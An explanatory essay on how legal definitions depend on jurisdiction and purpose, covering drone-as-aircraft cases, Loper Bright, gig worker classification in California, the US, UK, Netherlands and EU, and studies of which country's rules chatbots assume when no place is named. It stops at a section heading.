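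Taylor returned to court over Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules for drones under 55 pounds. The rules originally required a certified remote pilot and allowed flights only in daylight or twilight and within the pilot's line of sight. Taylor now argued that recreational models were not aircraft at all. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), Judge Merrick Garland rejected this argument, at least for the purposes of the 2012 Act, because Congress had called them aircraft in that Act. He found Taylor's reading of the older definition, the one at issue in Pirker's case, "at best" counterintuitive, but did not decide whether that definition alone would have given the FAA enough authority.

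Three months later, Congress repealed the hobby exemption, as the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile show. A narrower exception replaced it. According to PolicyRisk's *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft*, recreational flyers must now register and mark their drones and pass a knowledge and safety test, among other conditions. The U.S. Code (2023) still defines an unmanned aircraft as an aircraft that nobody on board can control, so the question in Pirker's case is settled for US aviation law.

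### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Even after people agreed that drones are aircraft, they still had to decide which rules should apply to them. Many aviation rules, including the duty to see and avoid other aircraft, were written for aircraft with a pilot on board. Gayed (2026), in *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*, an investment newsletter, explains that a company needs an air carrier certificate to carry other people's goods by drone beyond the pilot's sight. The certificate falls under rules written for charter airlines and air taxis, so the company must then ask for exemptions from the rules that don't fit an aircraft with nobody on board. By Gayed's count, the FAA has certified only seven drone delivery operators this way since 2019.

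The FAA proposed a dedicated set of drone rules, Part 108, in August 2025. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version had been under government review since 10 July and that Congress's deadline was four days away. Right of way is one difficult part. Under the proposal, a piloted aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, with exceptions for aircraft using airports and for some busy airspace and densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January. Classifying both machines as aircraft does not determine which should give way. Until the FAA publishes a final rule, a model should describe Part 108 as a proposal, even if the deadline has passed.

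### One word in an insurance policy

None of these decisions determines what "aircraft" means in a private contract. In April 2016, a photographer's drone hovering at eye level at a wedding event in California hit a guest, who said she lost the sight in one eye. She sued the photographers. Their liability insurance excluded injuries arising from the use of any "aircraft" but did not define the word. Her lawyer argued that a camera drone was a piece of equipment, since it could not carry people or cargo.

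In *Philadelphia Indemnity Insurance Company v. Hollycal Production, Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ruled for the insurer. California courts read an insurance policy as a layperson would, unless the parties used a word in a technical sense. The judge therefore took the ordinary meaning of "aircraft" from a dictionary, "a vehicle (such as an airplane or balloon) for traveling through the air", and cited the aviation definitions only for comparison. He found that the ordinary meaning did not require passengers, cargo or a pilot aboard. The insurer no longer had to defend the photographers and could recover the roughly $17,000 it had already spent on their defense.

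The judge applied the same label as the NTSB, but he could have decided differently without contradicting it, because he was deciding what the word meant in one policy. The dictionary defines an aircraft as a kind of vehicle, which is a little awkward after *McBoyle*, where the Supreme Court refused to count an airplane as one.

The ruling is a weak precedent. Covington's *Insurance Considerations Amid Increased Use of Drones* (2021) points out that the policy left the term undefined and that the insured did not oppose the insurer's motion. California law reads exclusions narrowly and resolves ambiguities against the insurer, but this did not help the photographers, because the judge found no ambiguity. If they had opposed the motion, they might have shown him one by citing another exclusion in the same policy. It listed helicopters and gliders alongside "aircraft", which suggests that the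 drafters did not use the word for everything that flies. But that exclusion extended to any flying craft, so the insurer might well have won under it anyway.

A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and California's state courts are the final authority on California insurance law. Yet *Insuring Your Construction Project's Eye In The Sky*, a guide for builders from the law firm Taft, says the case "has answered the question" of whether drones are aircraft under standard liability policies. A model trained on many pages like that could easily repeat the overstatement.

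Congress also gives words special meanings for limited purposes. For example, a provision reproduced in the U.S. Code counts some educational and research flights as having a "recreational purpose" under the hobbyists' exception, so a university class may legally be flying for recreation even when its students are being assessed.

Definitions also vary between countries. Under the European Union's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, an aircraft is a machine that can support itself in the atmosphere through reactions of the air, other than reactions against the earth's surface. An ordinary drone qualifies because its rotors push against the air. A hovercraft does not, and neither does a rocket, which rises on the thrust of its exhaust. In the United States, however, the FAA's regulations list unmanned rockets among aircraft, as the NTSB noted. EU law also exempts some light camera drones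 from operator registration if they meet the rules for toys, so a drone there can be both an aircraft and a toy.

### An order of deference

A model can work down a list of authorities, once it knows the place and the purpose of the question:

1. A definition in the statute that governs the question. For US aviation safety, Congress has defined an unmanned aircraft as a kind of aircraft.
2. A court ruling that is binding in that jurisdiction. Courts decide what a statute's words mean, so a model should read the definition together with such rulings. The legislature can still change the words afterwards.
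3. A valid regulation. Part 107 binds drone pilots, whereas the 2015 registration rule did not bind hobbyists between the court's decision taking effect and Congress's restoring it.
4. Agency guidance, such as the FAA's 1981 circular.
5. Persuasive opinion, meaning rulings from courts that the decision-maker need not follow, and the views of lawyers and scholars.
6. Ordinary usage.

The ranking applies to one question at a time. Ordinary usage comes last for aviation safety because Congress has defined "aircraft", but it came first for the wedding photographers because their policy had no definition. A decision by a body like the NTSB ranks between a court ruling and guidance, since the board's own judges follow it in later penalty cases but courts don't have to.

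The source of a statement's authority is also worth checking. The FAA's *What is an unmanned aircraft system (UAS)?* is only a web page, but it repeats the statutory definition, which would still bind people if the FAA deleted the page. A failed legal challenge does not necessarily give guidance more authority. Taylor's first case also challenged an FAA circular that restricted model aircraft flights around Washington, but he filed after the 60-day limit, so Kavanaugh never considered whether the circular was lawful.

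If someone in the United States asks, "Is my drone an aircraft?", a good answer would be: "Yes, it is under federal aviation law. Congress defines an unmanned aircraft as a type of aircraft, so FAA safety rules apply even if you only fly for fun. The word can mean something different in an insurance policy or a state tax law. If you're asking about one of those, I can look at the wording if you send it to me."

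### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), US judges who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's reading carries less weight.

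Courts may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. They must also respect a choice Congress has validly left to an agency, for instance by authorising it to define a term. The specific results courts reached under *Chevron* remain precedents.

The change hardly affects whether drones count as aircraft. The NTSB thought the definition of "aircraft" was clear, and Garland decided Taylor's second case without *Chevron* because the FAA neither asked for that deference nor needed it. The NTSB did defer to the FAA on whether the regulation against reckless flying applied to Pirker's drone. But deference to an agency's reading of its own regulation is a separate doctrine, which the Supreme Court narrowed in 2019 and did not overrule in *Loper Bright*.

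*Loper Bright* matters more where Congress has not written a definition that fits. Judges are likely to defer less than before to an agency that changes its interpretation, as the FAA arguably did about model aircraft between 1981 and 2013. Courts may also reject the securities regulator's 2026 interpretation on crypto tokens. In such cases a model should tell the user how the agency reads the statute and that a court could read it differently. The user may still prefer to comply, because an agency can start an expensive case long before any court rules. Much legal commentary predates June 2024, so a model may have learned the *Chevron* doctrine as current law.

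### Reporting a decision without endorsing it

The drone cases give some support to the objection that this order favours whoever holds power. Pirker settled before a court could review the board's reading. The insurer won its label from a judge who heard nobody on the other side. Taylor beat the FAA in May 2017, but Congress undid his victory by the end of the year. If models repeat official labels to millions of people, those labels may come to seem natural, and fewer people may think of contesting them.

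The usual reply is that reporting who decides is different from endorsing the decision. Judges often make this distinction. The FAA told Kavanaugh that registering hobbyists would improve safety. He granted that it might, but held that the statute forbade the requirement. He took no position on whether Congress should change the statute, writing only, "Perhaps Congress should do so. Perhaps not." The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the word "detached" for statements about what a rule requires that don't endorse the rule. For example, someone who eats meat can tell a vegetarian friend not to order a dish because it has meat in it, without accepting that eating meat is wrong.

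But the distinction only helps if the user can see it. A bare "yes, it's an aircraft" sounds like the model's own view. If the model says "Congress defines it as an aircraft," the user knows who decided and whom they would have to persuade to change the definition.

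## Which place's rules apply: gig workers as employees

Each jurisdiction has its own test for who counts as an employee. A courier doing the same job for the same app is probably an employee in Amsterdam, a "worker" in London and an independent contractor in Los Angeles, and all three classifications can be correct.

The tests are easier to compare when applied to the same job. Suppose a courier delivers restaurant meals on their own bicycle. The app sets the pay for each delivery, but the courier chooses when to log on and can turn orders down. The company can end the work by deactivating the courier's account.

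The law of the place where the courier rides usually applies, and the platform's home country matters much less. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court applied British employment law to a dispute between London drivers and companies including a Dutch one. A company normally cannot escape local rules by writing another country's law into the contract. In the European Union, such a clause cannot remove mandatory protections that an employee has in the country where they habitually work. Several layers of law can also apply in one place. A courier in Los Angeles has rights under federal and state law, and some US cities add their own pay rules.

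### Control, economic reality and the ABC test

Under a control test, a court looks at who decides how, when and where someone works, who provides the tools, and who can end the arrangement. Judges in English-speaking countries developed the test partly to decide when a business must pay for harm its workers cause, and they still use it for that. In July 2026 a New York appeals court revived a motorist's claim against Uber over a 2020 crash. Human Resources Director's *Uber can't dodge lawsuit by calling driver an independent contractor* (2026) reports that Uber had not proved its driver was a contractor, so a jury can decide the question.

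The Dutch test for employment also includes control. According to COMPTRASEC's *International Legal News The Netherlands* (2024), the Civil Code treats a contract as employment if one person pays another to work under the payer's direction and control.

Control is hard to assess in app work because managers give workers few direct orders and don't tell them when to start. But software offers the jobs, sets the price and can cut off workers whose ratings fall, and judges have disagreed about whether this amounts to an employer's control.

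The economic reality test comes from US federal wage law. A court or agency asks whether workers depend economically on a company for work or are in business for themselves. A law firm's analysis in WisBusiness, *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), points out that how much people earn and whether they have other income do not determine this dependence. A student who works as a rider for pocket money can be economically dependent in this sense.

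The ABC test starts from the assumption that the worker is an employee. To rebut it, the hiring company must prove all three of these things:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

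A plumber who fixes a leak in a clothes shop easily satisfies B because the shop does not sell plumbing, but a cake decorator who works regularly for a bakery does not. The company must prove every element, so the ABC test usually classifies more people as employees than the other two tests do.

### California: the ABC test and an exception to it

The California Supreme Court adopted the ABC test for the state's wage orders in *Dynamex* (2018), a case about delivery drivers whose company had converted them from employees to contractors. The legislature extended the test to most other state employment law through AB5, which took effect in January 2020. Under AB5 our courier would probably be an employee. It is hard to see delivery as outside the usual business of a company that sells delivered meals, though platforms argue that their business is software that connects restaurants, customers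 and couriers. Most couriers also have no delivery business of their own.

The choice of test can decide a case by itself. In *Lawson v. Grubhub*, a federal judge in California held in 2018 that a food delivery driver was a contractor under the state's older control test. An appeals court sent his wage claims back to be reconsidered under the newer test from *Dynamex*. In 2023 the same judge held, on the same facts about his job, that he had been an employee for those claims.

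By then, California's voters had changed the law for later drivers by approving Proposition 22 in November 2020. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) notes that Uber and Lyft heavily financed the campaign. Under Proposition 22, an app-based driver is an independent contractor if the company does not set the driver's hours, require them to accept particular jobs, or stop them from working for rival apps or in other occupations. Despite the word "driver", the measure also covers deliveries by bicycle. Our courier therefore probably counts as a contractor, provided the company allows work for rivals. The company's power to deactivate the courier's account does not change that classification, although the contract must list the grounds for deactivation and offer an appeal.

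A group of drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22, which had taken drivers out of workers' compensation, the insurance scheme for injuries at work. They relied on a clause in the state constitution that gives the legislature "plenary", or full, power over workers' compensation. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024). It held that the legislature's power is full but not exclusive, so voters can also legislate on the subject through a ballot initiative.

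Headlines that said the court had "upheld Prop 22" were right about the result but slightly too broad. The court ruled on the section that classifies drivers and did not consider whether other provisions improperly limit the legislature. According to the Federalist Society's *California Supreme Court Upholds Prop 22*, the ruling leaves lawmakers a way to pass new workers' compensation laws for app-based drivers.

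### Federal wage law and the rule of November 2026

A state ballot measure cannot change federal law, so our Californian courier may still have a claim to the federal minimum wage. That depends on the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which defines "employ" so broadly that it includes allowing someone to work.

The US Department of Labor, which enforces the Act, has repeatedly changed its test for who counts as an employee, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) recounts. In January 2021 the department issued a rule that gave extra weight to two "core" factors, the worker's control over the work and opportunity for profit or loss. The Biden administration delayed the rule and then withdrew it. In March 2022 a federal court struck down both the delay and the withdrawal, so the rule legally had been in force all along. In January 2024 the department replaced it with a rule that lists six factors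 to weigh together, with no fixed ranking. The department said at the time that giving the core factors extra weight was in tension with longstanding case law.

On 19 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor brought back the core factors in a new rule. Its *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) describes the rule as substantially similar to the 2021 version and consistent with federal appeals court decisions. The rule takes effect on 22 January 2027. Until then the 2024 rule formally remains in place, although the department told its investigators in May 2025 to stop applying it.

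Our courier's case is difficult even under the simpler rule, because the core factors conflict. The freedom to choose hours and decline orders suggests a contractor. But contractors typically make business decisions that affect their profit, such as investing in equipment or hiring helpers, whereas employees can usually earn more only by working longer or faster. A courier whose app fixes the price is in much the same position as an employee, and a bicycle is a small investment. The other factors are how much skill the work needs, how permanent the relationship is, and how far the work forms part of the company's production process. Delivering meals takes little special training and is central to the service, both of which suggest employment.

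The department would probably still call the courier a contractor because it emphasizes who controls the schedule. A court could disagree, and after *Loper Bright* it has little reason to defer to an agency that has argued both sides within three years. In *Razak v. Uber*, two federal juries in 2024 each failed to agree on whether Uber drivers in Philadelphia were employees.

A win under federal law would also not settle the courier's status elsewhere, because the new rule does not change classification under the tax code or override state law. In New Jersey, for example, a courier could lose a federal claim and win a state one, because the state has its own ABC test.

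### The UK's "worker"

British employment law has three main categories. Employees have the full set of rights, including protection against unfair dismissal once they qualify for it. People in business for themselves have few rights. "Workers" fall between the two and agree to do work personally for someone who is not their client or customer. They get the minimum wage and paid holiday but cannot claim unfair dismissal or redundancy pay.

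In *Uber v Aslam*, the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers once they were logged on in their area and ready to accept trips. Uber set the fares and wrote the contract terms. It monitored how often drivers refused trips and could log them off for refusing too many. It used passengers' ratings to manage drivers and restricted their contact with passengers to stop them building up their own customers. The contract described the drivers as independent, but the court refused to start from the contract because the legislation is meant to protect people who are in no position to negotiate one.

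Much of this applies to our courier, who cannot set prices and could lose access to the app. But in 2023 the same court held that Deliveroo's riders were not in an employment relationship for the purpose of the human right to form and join trade unions, mainly because they could send almost anyone to do a delivery in their place.

The description of our courier leaves out whether the contract allows substitutes. The courier is probably a worker if it does not, but may well be self-employed if it does and the right is real. A model that applied *Uber v Aslam* to every gig job in Britain would miss this difference, which it could discover by asking the courier one question.

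### The Netherlands after the 2021 Uber ruling

Deliveroo's Dutch riders could also send substitutes, but in March 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a ruling that they were employees. Deliveroo had first hired riders on temporary employment contracts and from 2018 used only contracts for services, and the trade union FNV sued. According to De Brauw's *Dutch Supreme Court delivers landmark decision* (2023), the court agreed that free hours and the right to send a substitute pointed towards self-employment, but held that they were compatible with an employment contract. The substitution clause carried little weight because riders rarely used it. When classifying the relationship, the court treated what the parties had meant to call it as irrelevant.

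The court considered all the circumstances together, including how the company set pay, whether the riders took any commercial risk, and how far their work was part of the business. WageIndicator's *Deliveroo / FNV (Supreme Court)* records that riders had no influence over their pay and that more than two-thirds did not see themselves as entrepreneurs. An adviser to the court had proposed a simpler test, based on whether the work belongs to the company's core activities. The court declined to adopt it because Dutch and European legislators were already working on the question.

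The dispute over Uber's drivers began similarly but has so far ended differently. In September 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that the drivers were employees. According to *Another win for workers* (Toh, 2021), the court reasoned that Uber's algorithm allocated rides and set prices, and that its ratings had a disciplining effect, which the court called a "modern relationship of authority". Uber appealed, and several drivers joined the appeal on its side.

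By October 2023 the appeal court had concluded that most of the circumstances pointed towards employment. But no one disputed that the drivers who had joined the case on Uber's side were entrepreneurs. If being an entrepreneur could change the result, two people doing identical work through the same app might have different statuses, which the judges thought very undesirable. They asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

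The Supreme Court (Hoge Raad, 2025) replied that this could happen. No factor takes priority, and judges may consider a driver's business outside the app, such as how many other clients they have and how they are taxed. Both sides could base arguments on the Deliveroo test, and two lawyers who had argued for the union against Deliveroo, Stefan Sagel and Irina Timp, now appeared for Uber.

On 27 January 2026 the appeal court overturned the 2021 ruling. Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026) reports that the court found six drivers to be self-employed because they had invested in their cars, chose their hours and could refuse rides. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) adds that the court relied on their financial risk and on the fact that many drivers use several platforms. According to act legal's *Uber drivers are not automatically employees*,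 other drivers may be employees, but the court had too little information about individual drivers or groups to say which.

Some legal commentary goes beyond that limit. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) summarises the ruling as a decision that Uber drivers are independent contractors, which is too general. Repeating the 2021 ruling as if it still stood is the opposite mistake. DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026) reported that FNV was considering an appeal to the Supreme Court. Dutch litigants normally have three months to file one, so a model should look for a later decision or a pending case before it answers.

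Our courier is much more like the Deliveroo riders than the six drivers. A bicycle costs far less than a taxi, and nothing in the example suggests a separate business, so a Dutch court would probably find that the courier has an employment contract. It might decide otherwise for another courier who rode for the same app but also had other clients and their own delivery business.

### The European presumption

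The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires member states to create a rebuttable presumption of employment. If the facts indicate that a platform controls someone's work, a court must treat that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Our courier could point to the fixed pay and the threat of deactivation. The platform would then have to show that the courier was self-employed.

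This differs from the ABC test, in which the company has to prove its case even if the worker has shown nothing about control. Each country's own law still helps to define control and employment, so two countries could implement the directive faithfully and still classify our courier differently. The presumption does not have to apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

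That was also the deadline for national laws, and most countries missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that three of the 27 member states (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) had adopted the required laws by the day before. About half of the others were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

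The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments, so a courier generally cannot rely on it directly in a lawsuit against a private company. National courts must still read existing law in line with it as far as they can. It would therefore be wrong to tell a courier in Berlin that German law has presumed them to be an employee since 2 December.

### What the ILO convention leaves to each country

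In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, adopted a convention setting its first binding standards for gig workers, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. *UN labour organisation sets first international employment standards for gig workers* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a central aim is to stop platforms from avoiding minimum wages and social security by classifying workers as contractors. But Roberto Suarez Santos, head of the main international employers' body, welcomed the convention because countries can still determine employment status under their own laws.

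These accounts are compatible if the convention requires governments to stop companies from calling employees contractors but leaves each country's law to decide who is an employee. On that reading, the convention does not determine our courier's status in any country. It binds only countries that ratify it, and the ILO cannot enforce it, although complaints to the organisation can put pressure on governments. The United States has left many ILO conventions unratified.

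### The same courier in each place

The table gives the courier's likely position in early December 2026.

| Place and law | Test | Likely status | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, state law | Proposition 22's conditions; the ABC test if the company fails them | Independent contractor | Whether legislators will pass new workers' compensation rules for app work |
| United States, federal wage law | Economic reality, with two core factors from 22 January 2027 | Uncertain; the Department of Labor would probably say contractor | Whether courts will follow the new rule |
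| United Kingdom | Personal work for someone who is not a client or customer | Worker, if the courier has to make the deliveries personally | Whether the contract gives a real right to send a substitute |
| Netherlands | Work, pay and authority, judged on all the circumstances | Employee | How much weight a courier's other business activity carries |
| Italy, Slovakia and Estonia | Presumption of employment where the platform controls the work | Employee, unless the platform proves otherwise | How much control triggers the presumption |
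| Other EU states | Existing national tests | Varies | When each state will adopt the presumption |

### What platforms and unions argue

Platforms argue that their workers value independence and would lose it as employees. Uber can point to the drivers who joined its side in Amsterdam. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, welcomed the new federal rule because clearer tests let companies hire contractors with confidence, which also helps sole proprietors who don't work through apps.

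Unions and rights groups reply that gig workers often have little independence, because a company that sets the price and controls access to the work has most of an employer's power. They also point to low pay. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the minimum wage. The two also cite a European Commission estimate that a minority of platform workers, one in five, are wrongly classified as contractors.

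None of this evidence settles anyone's legal status. Many self-employed people earn very little, and some employees choose their own hours. The Dutch Supreme Court found no legal conflict between choosing one's hours and being an employee, but platforms can answer that the conflict is commercial, since a company that owes wages for every hour has a reason to limit who logs on. After Spain passed a law to protect delivery riders in 2021, Deliveroo decided to leave the country, and Glovo planned to hire only a fifth of its workforce. Toh treats these decisions as ways of avoiding the law, while a platform could cite them as proof that reclassification leaves people with less work. Both could be right, and a model that describes the dispute should attribute each argument to whoever makes it.

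### Self-employed people with employment rights

UK employment law has a middle category, "worker", for some people who are not employees but still have rights at work. British tax law has no such category, so a driver with worker status can be entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay while filing a tax return as a self-employed person. Germany's "employee-like persons" and Canada's "dependent contractors" also get some of an employee's protections without becoming employees.

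Other places give contractors specific rights. Proposition 22 guarantees California's app-based drivers at least 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on a job, but not for waiting time. New York City has set a minimum pay rate for app-based restaurant delivery workers since 2023, even though the apps treat them as contractors. According to the Hoge Raad ruling, the Dutch competition authority believes that self-employed people who do the same work side by side with employees may agree on prices together, which competition law would normally forbid.

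Some protections hardly depend on whether a worker counts as an employee. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to fire drivers, seven months after the appeal court found that six of its drivers were self-employed. So our courier, who fears deactivation, may have a legal remedy for it even if a claim to employment would fail.

A courier who asks "Am I an employee?" may really want to know whether the company owes them holiday pay, or whether it can close their account without a reason. Answering that practical question is more useful than classifying the courier, and sometimes easier, but the answer still depends on where they work.

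If our courier mentions they ride in Rotterdam, a good answer would be: "You are probably an employee under Dutch law, even though you choose your own hours. In 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court held that Deliveroo riders with similar freedom were employees. A court might decide differently if you also have other clients or run your own delivery business."

If the courier doesn't say where they work, the model should ask instead of silently assuming a place. It could reply, "That depends on where you work. The job you describe would probably make you an employee in the Netherlands but an independent contractor under California law. Which city do you ride in, and can you send someone else to do your deliveries?"

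## What chatbots assume when no country is named

People often ask chatbots about tax, sick pay or benefits without saying where they live. The model can ask which country they mean, keep to general principles, compare several countries, or assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, recorded which country's rules models used in these cases and whether the language of the question affected the choice.

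### The audit

Wang and Suresh tested seven models, four from US companies (versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama) and three from Chinese ones (two Qwen models and DeepSeek). They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and left out the names of countries, statutes and agencies. Each prompt had an English and a Chinese version.

The study also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of the user's message. There were three conditions: no system prompt, an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and a "forced-single-answer" instruction to give only one answer, the model's "single best response". Seven models, 60 prompts, two languages and three conditions make 2,520 responses.

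A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each response, labelled it by the country whose rules it mainly used. Named institutions counted as evidence, so a response that relied on the IRS, the US tax agency, was labelled American even if it never mentioned the United States. The table gives the results with no added system prompt.

| Developers | Language of prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single place | Several places | General principles |
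|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| US | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| Chinese | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% |

The language of the prompt mattered much more than the developer's home country. American models almost never applied US rules to a Chinese prompt. Wang and Suresh measured the effect of language by taking the share of responses that used Chinese rules when the prompt was in Chinese and subtracting the share when it was in English. For the American models, this gap was 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points (95% interval 17.1 to 65.0). The gap ran in the same direction in all seven models and all three conditions, but its size is uncertain because there were so few models.

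English prompts mostly produced comparisons or generalities, so a Canadian who asked in English would usually not have received a purely American answer. Someone in Toronto who asked in Chinese would have been worse off, because about half of the responses to Chinese prompts used China's rules.

### What the forced answers measure

When the system prompt demanded a single answer, the share of responses to English prompts that used US rules roughly tripled, from a pooled figure of about 24% without an added prompt to 74.5%. The share of responses to Chinese prompts that used Chinese rules hardly changed, going from a pooled figure of about 51% to 53.3%. In the Chinese-developed models, that share fell from 61.7% to 46.1%, while general answers rose to 47.2%. A single general answer also satisfies the instruction, and many responses to Chinese prompts took that form.

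Wang and Suresh call this condition a "commitment test". The instruction discourages comparisons, which reveals the country a model defaults to when it has to choose. It cannot help the model find the right country because it contains no information about where the user is. The 74.5% therefore does not estimate how often ordinary users get American rules. It is more relevant to products that require a short answer or a single label, where operators create similar pressure without meaning to.

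Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location or state the scope of their answer, but none of their three system prompts told a model to do either, so these prompts did not test that remedy. The plain "helpful assistant" prompt made little difference to how often models committed to one country.

The audit has other limits. Its prompts were noun phrases without context, whereas a real user might mention a city or reply to a follow-up question. The labels had no category for responses that asked where the user was, so the audit didn't measure how often models asked. A second person relabelled only 150 responses. The two sets of labels matched for 83% of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The Chinese prompts may also have contained hints about the country that the English ones lacked. One used *xingzheng fuyi*,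 "administrative reconsideration", the name of a procedure in mainland Chinese law.

The researchers did not study users, but they cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax guidance that had applied US rules to Canadians. This suggests that some people act on such answers, though nobody knows how many notice the mistake before acting on it.

### More languages and real questions

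English and Chinese are unusual because one country produces a very large share of the online writing in each. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages. The answers depend on place, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. In the 11 languages other than English, an average of 50% of responses included the US answer. Coincidence would explain only 26%, because some other places share the US answer.

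This finding seems to contradict the audit, in which Chinese prompts hardly ever led to American rules. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies counted responses. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any response that included the US answer, even in a list. In 17.5% of responses the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one, and in 6.5% the American answer replaced the local one. Wang and Suresh would have classified most of the longer lists as "several places".

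Models also favoured the larger countries within a language. Spanish answers fitted Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than they should have, and Bolivia and Honduras less often. English answers fitted Australia, New Zealand and South Africa too rarely.

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used 3,077 real English questions that people had asked chatbots. One of its criteria was US bias. A response failed if the question didn't indicate a country and the model presented American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. For example, someone asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and a model listed the IRS and other US agencies. A response passed if the model clearly labelled such details as American or told the user to check local rules.

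Without web search, GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate, 3% to 5% depending on the type of question, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 13% to 14%. Search lowered Gemini's rate to between 9% and 10% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from about 10% to 21%, possibly because searches in English return many American pages.

These rates are much lower than those in the audit, but most of the questions had little to do with local rules. Only 247 were about legal matters, so the rate for questions that depend on jurisdiction could be considerably higher. The criterion is also hard to apply. Agreement between two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.28, and 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. GPT-5.4-mini did the scoring at scale. The figures are good enough to show that the problem occurs with real questions, but I would not rank models by them.

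### When the model knows the place

A chatbot may still get the law wrong when the user names the place. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts about housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They removed clues to the location and told three models from late 2024 that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers compared 900 summaries with the real provisions.

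The summaries contained errors in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Excluding small errors, such as a reference to the neighbouring subsection, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%. The models made up a whole statute in only 0.5% of responses. The usual error was to misdescribe a real statute or cite a section of it that did not exist. One model, asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before the final court date, cited a section about prisoners challenging the loss of their parole.

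Reliability varied by law as well as by city. Models cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and got it wrong every time. They got Australia's national employment statute wrong in 39% of citations. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because people write less about them online. That explanation fits this contrast but remains untested.

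Newer models do better, at least on multiple-choice questions. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the laws of China, California and Germany. When a question named one place, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all chose the right legal conclusion at least 98% of the time. They were much worse at citing the exact provision, so a user who needs it should still look it up.

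### Which cues a model can use

A stated place is the best cue to which country's rules apply, provided the question is about that place. Someone who mentions being on holiday in Spain may be asking about a job in Ireland. Named institutions and forms are nearly as good. The scoring guide for *WILDSEEK* counts a US state, a W-2 tax form, Britain's NHS or its Universal Credit benefit as signs of a country.

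Some of the guide's other cues are less certain. It treats Medicare as American, but Australia's public health insurance has the same name. A dollar sign could be Canadian or Australian, and about twenty countries use the euro. Even a cue that identifies the country may not be enough. Mentioning a W-2 suggests that a worker is in the United States but not which state, and a courier's employment status can depend on the state.

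Operator settings can be strong evidence of which country is relevant. If a payroll company tells the model that all its customers employ people in the Netherlands, the model can reasonably start from Dutch law. A location guessed from an internet connection is weaker evidence, because people travel and use networks that hide where they are.

Models also tend to overuse location settings. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models a user's country along with requests unrelated to geography, such as writing a metaphor about time. In the worst case, Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the country in 31.7% of its responses, compared with 0.04% without the setting. Setting the location to "Unknown" still raised the rate to as much as 2.9%, so an operator who doesn't know the location should leave the field out.

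The language of a question is weak evidence of which country's law applies, though it is a good guide to which language to answer in. French is an official language in 29 countries, and Spanish or English narrows down the country no better. Japanese points more clearly to one country, but a Japanese speaker who asks how unemployment insurance works may be asking because they have just moved abroad and don't know the local system. Immigrants and international students often write in the language they find easiest.

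### What each remedy costs the user

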